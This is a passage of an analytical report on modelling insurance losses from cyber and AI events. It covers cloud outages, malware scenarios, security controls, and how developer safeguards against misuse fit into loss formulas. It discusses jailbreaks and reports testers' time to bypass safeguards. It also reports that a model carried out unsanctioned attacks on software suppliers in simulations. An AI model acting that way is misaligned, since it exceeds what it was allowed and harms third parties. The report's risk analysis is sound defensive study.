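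Spreading policies across countries does little to reduce an insurer's losses from the largest events. *Reducing Cyber Catastrophe Risk*, by Asiedu, Fullam and colleagues, used CyberCube's model to compare the 1-in-200-year loss of a mixed portfolio with the sum of its segments' separate losses. Mixing countries lowered the loss by 2%, while mixing firms that rely on different critical suppliers lowered it by 37%. Insurers can get only part of the 37% reduction because a few suppliers dominate. CyberCube estimates that Amazon Web Services has 31% of the global cloud market and Microsoft Windows has 72% of the desktop operating system market. By comparison, Florida, the largest natural catastrophe exposure in the world, accounts for 10.8% of US homeowners' premiums.

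### A cloud outage

Cyber models concentrate on two perils, widespread malware and outages of major IT services such as clouds, according to a white paper by Moody's. An outage is simpler to follow and may not involve a threat actor, since a technical fault can cause one.

Suppose us-east-1, the largest AWS region (a group of data centres in the eastern United States), goes down. Asiedu and colleagues put its share of the global cloud market at 5.5%. If the thousand mid-sized firms divide in the same proportion, 55 of them depend on it. Some of the 55 will keep working because they can switch to another region. CyberCube and Munich Re's *Key insights into systemic cyber risk* reports a 2025 survey of 93 cybersecurity experts, who judged that the best protection is to run critical applications in several regions of one provider. They didn't think having a second provider helped, because moving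 to it during an outage isn't feasible. If 11 of the 55 can switch regions, 44 lose service.

The experts expected a broad cloud outage to last hours to days and thought that more than 72 hours was unlikely. They estimated that a company would lose about 1% of its yearly revenue for one day without its most critical provider. For firms with revenue of 34.5 million dollars, that is 345,000 dollars each, or about 15 million for the 44 firms. If every AWS region failed at once, having a second region would not help, 310 firms would lose service, and the loss would be about 107 million. The loss from a one-day outage therefore changes sevenfold with the choice of single point of failure.

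The provider's downtime is an intensity measure because anyone can time it without looking at a customer's losses. However, it hardly varies between customers, as in the withdrawal of Fable 5.

### Malware that spreads by itself

The best published parameters for malware come from *Cyber Realistic Disaster Scenario Development and Modelling* (Georgiou, 2024), a white paper by the insurer Beazley, the reinsurer Munich Re and the broker Gallagher Re. One of its three scenarios, Lernaean Hydra, involves malware that arrives by phishing email and then spreads by itself. The paper places each firm in one of seven risk categories by industry and revenue, from RC1 (strongest controls) to RC7 (weakest). It then divides the attack into four steps. For each step, it sets the share of the remaining firms that the malware reaches and a success factor, the chance that the step works against a firm it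 reaches.

Suppose that all thousand firms are manufacturers in the middle category, RC4, and that the attack starts in their part of the world.

| Step | Share reached | Success factor (RC4) | Share of all firms left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access: an employee falls for the email | 75% | 35% | 26.3% |
| Privilege escalation: the malware gains administrator rights | 75% | 70% | 13.8% |
| Lateral movement: it spreads inside the firm | 70% | 80% | 7.7% |
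| Impact: it encrypts the firm's data | 100% | 85% | 6.6% |

The last figure is the product of all eight percentages. The malware gets into about 263 firms and interrupts business at about 66. For firms elsewhere, the team multiplies the footprint by 0.75, partly because an attack that starts during one region's working day reaches others at night.

In this scenario the average outage at an RC4 firm lasts 8 days. The team assumes that a company of this size loses 83% of its daily revenue during an outage. It counts only the gross margin on that revenue, 29% for a manufacturer, because insurance covers lost profit. A manufacturer with revenue of 34.5 million dollars a year earns a gross margin of 10 million, so each day of outage costs about 22,700 dollars and 8 days cost 182,000. Data recovery, forensic work and other fixed costs add 300,000. The total loss is 482,000 dollars, a damage ratio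 of 4.8% if annual gross margin is used as the value exposed.

The 66 interrupted firms lose 31.6 million dollars in total. The 197 firms where the attack got in but failed at a later step lose 32 million in total, if each pays the fixed costs of the steps that the malware completed. Georgiou assigns half of the fixed costs to initial access and a tenth to each of the next two steps. About 13 other firms are not infected but depend on a firm that is, and they lose about 1.2 million in total. The whole event costs about 65 million dollars, or 0.65% of the value exposed.

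Individual outages vary widely around the average. The team uses a lognormal distribution whose 90th percentile is twice its mean, so that some losses are large enough to reach the upper layers of an insurance programme. But two lognormal curves fit that description. If the mean is 8 days, one has a median of 5.9 days and a 1.8% chance of an outage longer than 30 days, while the other has a median of 1.6 days and a 5.1% chance. An insurer that covers only very large losses would get quite different estimates from the two.

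Georgiou's team ran the scenarios on 20,000 invented policies that resembled the world market and scaled up the results. Lernaean Hydra cost 247% of the market's yearly premium, and Autolycus, a poisoned software update, cost 200%. The third scenario, an attack on industrial companies, had the longest average outages, up to 30 days for the weakest firms, but it cost only 92% because its footprint was small.

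These figures have no probabilities attached. The team deliberately chose extreme values, mostly based on expert judgement. For outage times, it also used past claims, but these came from single attacks and had a median outage of 2.5 days, which the team considered too low for such extreme scenarios.

### Where the intensity is hidden

For the RC4 manufacturer, the damage ratio after an outage of $x$ days is

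$$D(x) = 0.03 + 0.83 \cdot \frac{x}{365}$$

The first term is the fixed cost and the second is the lost margin. Outage days take the place of wind speed, and the fixed costs and the share of revenue lost determine the vulnerability curve. But in the same malware attack, the average outage is 2 days for an RC1 firm and 14 for an RC7 firm, because firms with weak controls take longer to recover. A firm's outage days therefore depend partly on its vulnerability, just as a Mercalli reading depends partly on the buildings. In a cloud outage, the provider's downtime doesn't depend on the firm's vulnerability.

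The shares reached are part of the footprint because they are the same for all seven categories. The success factors serve as a fragility curve, but Georgiou gives them only once per scenario instead of at every level of intensity. The scenario's name, rather than a number, indicates the strength of the attack.

The models seem to lack a measure of attacker skill. Georgiou explains the relatively high success factors at initial access in the industrial scenario partly by the attackers' greater skill. They have a 50% chance of getting into the best-defended firms, compared with 10% for the phishing emails in Lernaean Hydra. Since the two groups also use different methods, these figures don't show how the chance of success changes with skill alone.

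AI could affect the calculation at the same point. The team gave phishing emails only a 10% chance of success against RC1 firms, even after allowing for emails written by AI. If better AI raised the success factor for RC4 firms from 35% to 50%, every later figure would rise by the same proportion, and the thousand firms would lose about 93 million dollars instead of 65 million. To estimate such an increase, a modeller would need a curve relating the quality of the attacker's AI to the success of the first step, and the paper doesn't contain one.

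The length of the outage affects the loss much less than the footprint does. Making outages 50% longer would raise the firms' loss by only about 10%, because most of it comes from fixed costs, while a 50% larger footprint would raise it by 50%. The cloud survey suggests that loss rises much more steeply with downtime. Its estimate for a one-day outage, 1% of revenue, is 15 times the $22,700 that Georgiou's formula gives for a day of lost margin. The survey asked about financial loss in general, while the formula counts only insured profit, which may explain part of the difference. Georgiou says nobody has systematically measured the share of revenue lost in an IT outage across many firms, though it should be measurable.

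### Revenue, sector and security controls

A larger firm loses more money per day but a smaller share of its revenue, because parts of a large firm can keep working. The share falls from 90% for firms with revenue under 20 million dollars to 60% for those above 10 billion. Fixed costs rise from 10,000 dollars to 25 million dollars over the same range. Sector determines the gross margin, which runs from 20% in food and agriculture to 100% in banking. Sector and revenue together determine the risk category.

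Changing only the risk category of one of the thousand manufacturers shows how much it matters in Lernaean Hydra:

| | RC1 | RC4 | RC7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the malware gets in | 7.5% | 26.3% | 45% |
| Chance that business stops | 1.2% | 6.6% | 17.0% |
| Average outage | 2 days | 8 days | 14 days |
| Average loss if business stops | $345,000 | $482,000 | $618,000 |
| Expected loss from the event | $14,000 | $65,000 | $156,000 |

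Better controls lower the expected loss by a factor of eleven, mostly by stopping the attack before it interrupts business. If the attack does interrupt business, they reduce the loss by less than half.

A category based on industry and revenue can't distinguish a careful manufacturer from a careless one of the same size. CyberCube's Portfolio Manager 6, released in July 2025, adds information about individual firms. According to CyberCube's announcement, it makes greater use of security scores and lets insurers enter security controls they learn about when they write a policy. Insurtech Insights' *CyberCube Launches Portfolio Manager Version 6* reports that it also includes regional differences in cloud outages and in the spread of ransomware.

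The controls are patch management (how quickly and well a firm installs software repairs), network segmentation (how far it divides its network into separate parts) and data backups. Each has four levels: Basic, Intermediate, Advanced and Optimal. Asiedu and colleagues estimated how much the 1-in-200-year loss would fall if every firm in a portfolio moved from Basic to Advanced:

| Control | Widespread ransomware | Widespread outage | All perils |
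|---|---|---|---|
| Patch management | 40% | none | 16% |
| Network segmentation | 40% | none | 16% |
| Data backups | 48% | 22% | 37% |
| All three | 80% | 22% | 57% |

For ransomware, the three controls act almost independently. Multiplying the remaining losses (0.60 × 0.60 × 0.52) leaves 19%, close to the 20% in the model's combined result. These are modelled figures for a whole portfolio, not observed losses. They reflect both fewer firms being hit and smaller losses at each one, so a modeller can't use them directly to shift a firm's damage curve. The experts in the 2025 survey estimated the two effects separately. They thought good controls could reduce the chance of being affected by widespread malware by 50% to 80%, and the financial impact by a similar amount. Together, those reductions would lower the expected loss by 75% to 96%.

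Portfolio Manager 6 also comes closer than Georgiou's tables to comparing an attacker's strength with a firm's defences. As a firm's security improves, fewer threat actors have the skill needed to break in, and fewer paths lead to severe damage. A modeller could represent better AI as an increase in the number of attackers with that skill.

In practice, many of the inputs are missing. Most insurers ask about these controls, but few record the answers consistently, especially for segmentation. For firms with missing answers, the model has an "Unknown" setting that represents a typical level of security.

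A control that protects firms in one event can expose them in another. In Autolycus, the attackers hide malware in an update to trusted software, so firms that install updates promptly are more likely to receive it. The success factor for initial access is 60% for RC1 firms and 20% for RC7. After the later steps, where strong firms do better, the share of firms interrupted is 5.7% for RC1, 7.0% for RC3 and 4.6% for RC7. A faulty new version of a shared AI model could likewise reach the firms that update first. A single vulnerability score for each firm would be wrong for such events.

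AI may also change how much each control reduces losses. CyberCube's *Rise of AI Demands New Approach to Cyber Underwriting* (2026) argues that AI shortens the time between a break-in and the disruption, sometimes so much that the damage occurs before the firm can contain the attack. In that case, a firm's ability to recover may affect its interruption losses more than traditional preventive controls do. Models would then need to give backups more weight relative to other controls.

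### Three models and the same firms

In 2023 the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter tested how closely three vendors' models agree. For *Under the Lens*, it built a sample of companies that resembled the cyber insurance market and ran it through the models of CyberCube, Guidewire Cyence and Moody's RMS. Each model estimated every company's average annual loss. Guy Carpenter then calculated the coefficient of variation of the three estimates (their standard deviation divided by their mean) and used machine learning to find which inputs predicted it. This let it separate, for example, the effects of a firm's country and size on the disagreement between models.

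Revenue mattered most. With its importance set to 100, industry scored 56, the inclusion of cover for regulatory fines 36, country 15 and the number of employees 5. The models' results differed most for firms with revenue under 5 million dollars, for which little incident data exists and modellers have to rely more on judgement. Above that level, the difference was roughly constant. For firms with revenue up to 50 million dollars, CyberCube and Cyence both gave higher losses than Moody's RMS. Cyence's losses were higher than CyberCube's for the small firms and lower for the large ones.

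Some of the disagreement came from how each vendor classified firms and regions. CyberCube sorted firms into 21 sectors, Cyence into 18 and Moody's RMS into 34. For cloud outages, Moody's RMS divided the world into three regions, while Cyence used regions as small as individual US states. The retail sector caused particular disagreement because CyberCube expected heavy losses there from fraud involving payment processors. The models also differed in how they represented insurance cover, which contributed to the disagreement but is separate from how hard an event hits a firm.

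Guy Carpenter reports the spread in relative terms, so the study doesn't show how far apart the models were in dollars. The spread also reflects event rates, footprints and damage together. Two models could give the same average annual loss for a firm even if one simulates rare, severe events and the other frequent, mild ones. The thousand firms fall in the range where the models differed less, but models with similar results can still share an error.

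The models have since changed. The vendor planned to treat ransom payments as a separate cost in version 5 of Portfolio Manager, which would remove one source of disagreement that Guy Carpenter had found. Version 6 added the security controls. Georgiou's team found its losses broadly similar in size to the extreme results of commercial models and called this somewhat reassuring. But the agreement is weak evidence that the footprints are right, because the team had already checked that its scenarios were extreme enough by working out how many firms an event would have to hit to cost the market a full year's premium.

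Most respondents to the expert survey thought a severe malware event could infect a quarter of the world's systems, close to the 26% of RC4 firms that Lernaean Hydra enters. The match is not fully independent support either, because Stephan Brunner and Tim Davy of Munich Re helped write the white paper and are also the survey's named experts. According to Insurance Portal's *Systemic cyber risk remains poorly defined*, the 2025 survey was the third, and its organisers planned another for 2026.

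### CyberCube's six families of AI events

The 2026 report by Laux and colleagues extends the cyber framework to AI and sorts events into six families by what goes wrong. The table's third column follows the report for the last two families and is inferred from the descriptions of the first four.

| Family | What goes wrong | How many firms one event can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Media, regulatory and protected information | The way an AI system is built, or what it produces, breaks the law | Usually one defendant, although a ruling can expose others |
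| 2. Output generation failure | A person acts on wrong information from an AI system | Usually one user, or many if they share a faulty model |
| 3. Automated decision failure | An AI system itself makes a harmful decision | Usually one firm and those it harms, or many if they share a faulty model |
| 4. AI physical perils | A bad decision injures people or damages property | Usually one site, or many if machines share a design |
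| 5. Adversarial exploitation | Attackers use AI, or exploit weaknesses in it | One firm for a tailored deepfake, many for an AI-enabled worm |
| 6. Supply chain and dependency failure | Part of the AI technology stack fails, or someone compromises or withdraws it | Potentially every user of a model at once |

Family 6 has a natural footprint, the customers of the failed supplier. A worm in family 5 also has one, as in Lernaean Hydra. In the other families, losses usually reach one firm at a time. For example, Deloitte's Australian office partly refunded the government for a report of about 440,000 Australian dollars after an AI model invented citations and experts. If a flaw in one model caused the same mistake at hundreds of firms, that event would have a footprint too. Laux and colleagues allow for this by listing a flawed model version among the single points of failure.

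The report sorts events into six families but provides no intensity scale or damage curve for any of them. Its second half contains a map of the AI supply chain and a grid in which insurers mark which of their policies cover each family. Moody's also notes that existing cyber models don't include every combination of a very small footprint and an extremely severe loss, so a fraud like the one at Arup could fall outside them.

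Family 6 is the easiest to model with existing methods, because a modeller could reuse the cloud calculation with an AI supplier in place of AWS. The supplier's downtime is easy to observe. For the other inputs, Laux and colleagues list what an insurer would have to ask each firm, such as how widely it has deployed AI, which other systems the AI can connect to, and whether it supplements employees or replaces them. They expect even honest answers to be incomplete and soon out of date, and suggest observing firms' systems more often, with the firms' consent.

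## Where safeguard strength enters the calculation

Cyber risk models assign a lower expected loss to firms with good controls. AI developers also reduce risk by training models to refuse harmful requests, running classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), checking and banning accounts, monitoring use, and releasing some models only to selected customers. Whether a modeller can treat these safeguards like a building's protective features depends on which part of the calculation they change.

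### Roof straps

Roof straps are metal connectors that tie a roof to the walls. They don't change how often a gust arrives or how strong it is, so a property model leaves the hazard module alone and adjusts the building's curve. The simplest adjustment multiplies the damage ratio by a factor below 1. Another raises the medians of the fragility curves, so that the building needs a stronger gust to reach the same damage. Suppose that straps raise all four medians in the wind example by 10%:

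| Gust at the site | Damage ratio without straps | Damage ratio with straps | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m/s | 15% | 10% | one third |
| 60 m/s | 41% | 31% | one quarter |
| 75 m/s | 67% | 56% | one sixth |

A constant factor of 0.75 would be right only near 60 m/s. Either way, the straps protect the building in every storm.

### Fewer attempts, weaker attempts or tougher targets

A developer's safeguard could enter the loss formula by lowering the yearly rate of attempts $\lambda$, the intensity $x$ that reaches the firm, or the firm's damage curve $D$.

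Suppose that criminals make 100 attempts a year on the thousand firms. Fifty of them use a capable closed model, meaning one that people can reach only through its developer's service, and each costs the victim 6% of its 10 million dollars. The other 50 don't use that model and cost 1% each. The yearly loss is 50 × $600,000 plus 50 × $100,000, or $35 million. A safeguard that is "90% effective" then has three possible results:

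| What the safeguard lowers | What happens | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 45 of the 50 criminals using the closed model give up | $8 million |
| Intensity | The same 45 attack anyway, without the model's help | $12.5 million |
| Damage curve | All 100 attempts cost a tenth as much | $3.5 million |

Developers' safeguards rarely change the damage curve the way a roof strap does, because they affect only attempts that use the developer's model. Refusals and classifiers withhold help, which lowers the intensity of any attack that still goes ahead. Account checks, bans and reports to the police make attempts harder or riskier, so they mainly lower the rate of attempts. Restricted release also lowers the rate, by reducing the number of people who can use the model.

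The closest equivalent to a strap is a safeguard inside a firm's own AI agent, such as training it to ignore a hijacker's instructions, because it protects that firm wherever the instructions come from. But even this safeguard reduces the number of harmful actions, which is the intensity measure for that kind of event. It doesn't change the share of the damage that the firm can reverse.

Safeguards can also change both the rate and the intensity. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out the link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although more people would probably attack if success became more likely. A model in which refusals affect only the intensity will therefore tend to understate their effect.

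### Ten tries against a 90% safeguard

A percentage measured on single requests can overstate the protection against someone who keeps trying. If a safeguard stops each try with a probability of 90%, the chance that at least one of $n$ tries succeeds is

$$P = 1 - 0.9^n$$

If a safeguard stops 90% of tries, and each try is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 65% over ten tries and 90% over 22. Keeping that chance to about 10% over ten tries would require a safeguard that stops about 99% of them.

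The formula assumes that the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, that one success is enough, and that nothing limits the number of tries. If the safeguard always stops the same requests, ten tries are no better than one, and the chance of success stays at 10%. If the developer bans the account after three blocked tries and the attacker can't return, the chance is 27%. If the attack needs three separate pieces of help, with ten tries at each, the chance is 28%. Account bans and refusals therefore reinforce each other, and attacks that need several pieces of help are easier to prevent than attacks that need only one.

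For an insurer, correlation between attackers matters more than correlation between one attacker's tries. Suppose ten attackers try once each, and each has a 10% chance of success. If their results are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is one in ten billion. If they all rely on a single weakness that lets in either everyone or nobody, the chance is 10%. The average loss is the same in both cases, but a catastrophe is much more likely when the results are correlated.

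The linked case is probably closer to the truth. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the institute's testers have found a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they have tested.

### When attackers can go elsewhere

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer can't ban users or repair weaknesses in copies that run on other people's computers. If 40% of attackers move from a closed model to an open-weight one, and the closed model's safeguard reduces the harm from the remaining 60% by 90%, the overall reduction is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%.

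This result assumes that those who move are typical attackers and do as much harm with the open model as they would have done with the closed one. More generally,

$$\text{reduction} = (1-m)\,s + m\,(1-q)$$

where $s$ is the safeguard's effect on those who stay, $m$ is the share of the original loss caused by those who move, and $q$ is the harm they do with the substitute relative to the unprotected closed model.

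| Assumptions ($s$ = 90%) | Overall reduction |
|---|---|
| The movers cause 40% of the loss, and the open model is just as useful | 54% |
| The movers cause 40% of the loss, and the open model is half as useful | 74% |
| The movers cause 70% of the loss, and the open model is just as useful | 27% |

The last row may be realistic if skilled criminals are the most likely to move. Under the first row's assumptions, even a perfect safeguard would achieve a reduction of only 60%. Strengthening the safeguard from 90% to 99% would add about 5 percentage points, while cutting the share who move from 40% to 30% would add 9. If those who stay each get ten independent tries, the reduction falls from 54% to 21%.

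Attackers can also do this with closed models. AISI found that basic, widely available attacks broke the safeguards of some recent closed systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. For a given type of request, the effective level of protection is therefore that of the least protected system capable enough for the crime.

### What testers have measured

Published measures of safeguard strength use two units that can't be converted into each other. One is the time AISI's experts need to find a weakness that works reliably. For biological misuse, which companies defend most heavily, that time rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two leading systems released six months apart. AISI expects a novice to need far longer. In cybersecurity, its testers needed six hours to get past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, according to the news site The Decoder. OpenAI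 then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

OpenAI reports that, in its own tests using requests that try to get round the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that gets through thus fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. A criminal's chance of getting help may not have fallen by the same factor, because OpenAI chose the requests and a criminal can choose others. The refusal rate also depends on who is asking, since OpenAI has trained Astra to be stricter with users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

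A model's capability is a poor guide to the strength of its safeguards. In a public competition that AISI analysed, scores on a standard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. A modeller therefore needs a separate variable for safeguard strength. That variable needs a value for each type of request, because AISI often found safeguards against other kinds of misuse much easier to bypass than those against biological misuse.

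Resistance to misuse also doesn't indicate how a model behaves when it acts on its own. Astra refuses more hacking requests than its predecessor, but AISI found in September 2026 that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A single safeguard score would therefore give the wrong direction for the change in risk from either misuse or the model's own unsanctioned actions.

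The rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours is about fortyfold, but the risk doesn't fall fortyfold, because the effect depends as much on attackers' patience as on the safeguard. Suppose attackers give up once the safeguard has taken them more time than they are willing to spend, and this limit follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 hours. A 10-minute barrier then deters about 1% of them, and a 7-hour barrier deters 30%. If novices need ten times as long as AISI's experts, the 7-hour barrier takes them 70 hours and deters 97%.

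### From testers' hours to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could do this conversion. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. This one concerns a hypothetical AI assistant and novices who have less than $30,000 and spend at least two weeks attempting some large-scale harm.

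Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need. Paid testers then try to get them answered, and the developer records how many answers each tester obtains over time. Graders score every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). The developer tests account bans separately. In the main test, it leaves the testers' accounts open but adds the delay each ban would have caused.

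The result is a function $W(r)$, the extra time needed to get $r$ requests answered. Clymer and colleagues treat it as uncertain and use a distribution, but a single value shows how it works. Without safeguards, a novice who makes $Q$ requests a month needs $r/Q$ months. With them, the same progress takes longer:

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + W(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

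Here $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{post}}$ are the chances of success after a given time, without and with safeguards. The yearly risk is

$$R = a\,L\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $L$ the loss per success and $f_T$ the distribution of the time that novices are willing to spend. The assistant's uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant. (The paper's printed formula for the no-assistant case contains $p_{\text{pre}}$, apparently a misprint, since the uplift could then never be positive.)

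Suppose ten novices a year each work for four months on average, and a success costs 100 million dollars. Each month of work adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of success without AI and 2 points with the unprotected assistant. If the safeguards double the time the work takes, each month adds 1 point.

| Situation | Average chance of success | Yearly risk | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 2% | $20 million | none |
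| Unprotected assistant | 8% | $80 million | $60 million |
| Protected assistant | 4% | $40 million | $20 million |

Halving the novices' pace therefore cuts the uplift by two thirds. If the safeguards slowed the work more than fourfold, the formula would give a negative uplift, though a real novice would stop using the assistant.

In the terms used above, Clymer and colleagues treat safeguards as part of the intensity, because $a$ and $L$ stay fixed and only the chance of success changes. They admit that some of their assumptions are false but maintain that a developer can make all of them conservative. The assumption that the number of attempts is fixed is the hardest to make conservative, because news of a weakness could attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

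The paper also simulates a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With its example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable level, because novices need time to finish their attempts. A developer that keeps testing and corrects problems within a month would therefore act in time. This result doesn't extend to most crimes against the thousand firms, because someone who wants a convincing fake invoice needs only a few answers. The paper concedes that its argument is hard to make for such harms.

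The final claim is also less certain than the roughly ten claims it rests on, such as that the testers are more competent than real novices and that the safeguards will stay in place. If those claims were independent and each had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be about 60%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett et al., 2025) discusses how to put a probability on such a top-level claim, though its example concerns a model's inability to enable serious cyber misuse, not safeguards. Touzet and colleagues argue that safety cases can't replace risk models because safety cases don't aim to estimate likelihood and severity. This objection is weaker here because Clymer and colleagues included a small risk model in their safety case, but they call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

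### How long a closed model's safeguard keeps its value

A safeguard on a closed model loses much of its value once an equally capable open-weight model appears. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models lagged closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months in October 2026, when the leading open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Epoch AI estimates that the lag in general capability has averaged four months, or 8 points on its index, since January 2026, compared with about three months in October 2025. AISI found that two earlier open models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months before them. That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

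These lags limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. Suppose the safeguards are perfect, every criminal switches to the best open model, and losses are proportional to the length of hacking task a model can complete. With a lag of 6.5 months and task lengths doubling every 4.7 months (AISI's February 2026 estimate), the frontier model can complete tasks about 2.6 times as long as the open model can. Losses are then 62% lower than if criminals could use the frontier model freely. If the lag shrinks to four months, the reduction is 45%. In both cases, losses grow as fast as they would without safeguards, but are delayed by the length of the lag.

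Some developers are looking for protections that remain in a model after someone downloads it. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked for open-weight protein models, but that further training by someone else might undo the protection.

AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the delay that safeguards provide, during which defenders can prepare. If firms use those months to repair their systems, the safeguard indirectly lowers their damage curves, and that benefit remains after the open models catch up. But repairs can also help attackers. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so even a firm that installed every update on the day it arrived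 would have been exposed.

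## Smooth curves and thresholds in the damage function

The wind examples used a lognormal curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. The shape of the curve for harm from AI systems is still an open question. Each candidate shape follows from a different account of how an attempt succeeds, and the candidates differ most for very weak and very strong attempts.

### Six candidate shapes

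The formulas below give the probability that an attempt of intensity $x$ succeeds against a firm. Multiplying this probability by the share of the firm's value that a successful attempt destroys gives the expected damage ratio. As before, $\theta$ is the intensity at which the probability is 50%, except in the step function, where it is the intensity at which the probability jumps.

| Shape | Formula | What would produce it |
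|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | $\Phi\left(\ln(x/\theta)/\beta\right)$ | Many independent factors multiply together to set each firm's breaking point |
| Logistic | $1/\left(1+(x/\theta)^{-k}\right)$ | Breaking points vary in nearly the same way, with more very weak and very strong firms |
| Step | 0 below $\theta$, 1 from $\theta$ upwards | Every firm depends on one obstacle, which an attempt either clears or doesn't |
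| Power law | $\min(1,\,a x^{b})$ | The attack has $b$ steps, and the chance of each grows in proportion to $x$ |
| Exponential | $1-e^{-rx}$ | The attacker makes about $x$ independent tries, and one success is enough |
| Beta-Poisson | $1-\left[1+\frac{x}{\theta}\left(2^{1/\alpha}-1\right)\right]^{-\alpha}$ | The same, but the chance per try differs between firms |

The exponential and beta-Poisson curves come from microbial risk assessment, in which public-health scientists estimate how many people will fall ill from microbes in food or water. In that field $x$ is the dose, the average number of microbes a person swallows, and $r$ is the chance that a single microbe survives the body's defences and starts an infection. The beta-Poisson curve lets $r$ vary according to a beta distribution, a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1. A smaller $\alpha$ means more variation. (The formula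 in the table is the usual approximation to the exact one.)

For a firm, the dose could be the number of tries in one campaign. If criminals send its staff about 100 fraudulent emails and each has a 1% chance of working, the exponential curve gives a 63% chance that at least one works. This is almost the same calculation as for repeated tries against a 90% safeguard. If some firms train their staff well and others don't, the beta-Poisson curve fits better, because one of the first few emails will work on the poorly trained firms, while it takes many more to deceive the others.

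In the next table, every curve reaches 50% at the same intensity $\theta$, except the step function, which jumps at $\theta$. The parameters are $\beta$ = 0.8, $k$ = 2, a power-law exponent of 2 and $\alpha$ = 0.5.

| Shape | $\theta/100$ | $\theta/10$ | $\theta/2$ | $2\theta$ | $10\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | under 0.001% | 0.2% | 19% | 81% | 99.8% |
| Logistic | 0.01% | 1% | 20% | 80% | 99% |
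| Step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Power law | 0.005% | 0.5% | 12.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Exponential | 0.7% | 7% | 29% | 75% | 99.9% |
| Beta-Poisson | 1.5% | 12% | 37% | 62% | 82% |

The lognormal and logistic curves are within one percentage point of each other at half and at twice the median, so it would be hard to tell them apart using incidents of moderate strength. At a tenth of the median, they differ fivefold. The two dose-response curves are nearly proportional to the dose at small doses, so halving a small dose roughly halves the risk, and no dose is safe under either curve.

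Weak attempts are also the most common, so the difference between the curves can dominate the total loss. Suppose the thousand firms face 1,000 attempts a year at a tenth of $\theta$, and each success costs 500,000 dollars. The yearly loss is zero under the step function and about 1 million dollars under the lognormal curve, 5 million under the logistic, 33 million under the exponential and 61 million under the beta-Poisson.

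### Ten steps that look like a threshold

A steep rise in losses can come from a smooth improvement in skill. If an attack has $n$ necessary steps, and the attacker completes each with probability $s$ independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds with probability

$$P = s^{n}$$

With ten steps, 100 attempts a year and a loss of 1 million dollars per success, the results are:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance that the attack succeeds | Expected loss per year |
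|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | $0.1 million |
| 80% | 11% | $10.7 million |
| 90% | 35% | $34.9 million |
| 95% | 60% | $59.9 million |

In this example, the chance of a successful attack follows a power law with an exponent of 10, so a 1% relative increase in each step's success rate always raises the overall chance by about 10%. On logarithmic axes, the graph is a straight line with no critical level. But an insurer would see about one successful attack in ten years at 50% per step and about eleven a year at 80%, and would probably conclude that the attackers' AI had crossed such a level.

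The jump shrinks if attackers can retry. With three independent tries at each step, a 50% chance per try becomes 87.5% per step, and the whole ten-step attack succeeds 26% of the time instead of 0.1%. The jump also shrinks if attackers who manage one step tend to manage the others, in which case the attack's chance of success can be as high as 50% even with one try per step.

Steps also differ in difficulty. If nine steps each have a 95% chance and the tenth only 5%, the attack succeeds 3% of the time. Perfecting the nine easy steps raises this only to 5%, while raising the hard one to 95% gives 60%, so the hard step is the bottleneck. Murray and colleagues describe a study in which Rodriguez and others looked for such steps in cyberattacks, drawing on more than 12,000 real incidents of AI use. They counted any step that takes at least 10% of the attack's total resources as a bottleneck,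 then measured how much AI reduces the resources it needs. But a bottleneck alone doesn't create a threshold. With the other nine steps fixed, the chance of success is 0.63 times the chance at the hard step. This is a straight line, so losses jump only if the model's skill at that step jumps.

OpenAI has published some evidence that skills appear abruptly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. The company tracks the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw transformative abilities emerge in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing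 mathematical questions one after another. Pachocki says it wasn't obvious beforehand that these abilities would appear at those levels.

The ten-step arithmetic may explain part of this. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next fragment rose from 40% at a loss of 0.91 to 47% at 0.76. The probability of a whole 100-fragment passage then rises about three-million-fold. Solving a problem isn't the same as reproducing a passage, so this is only an analogy for how much a small gain can compound.

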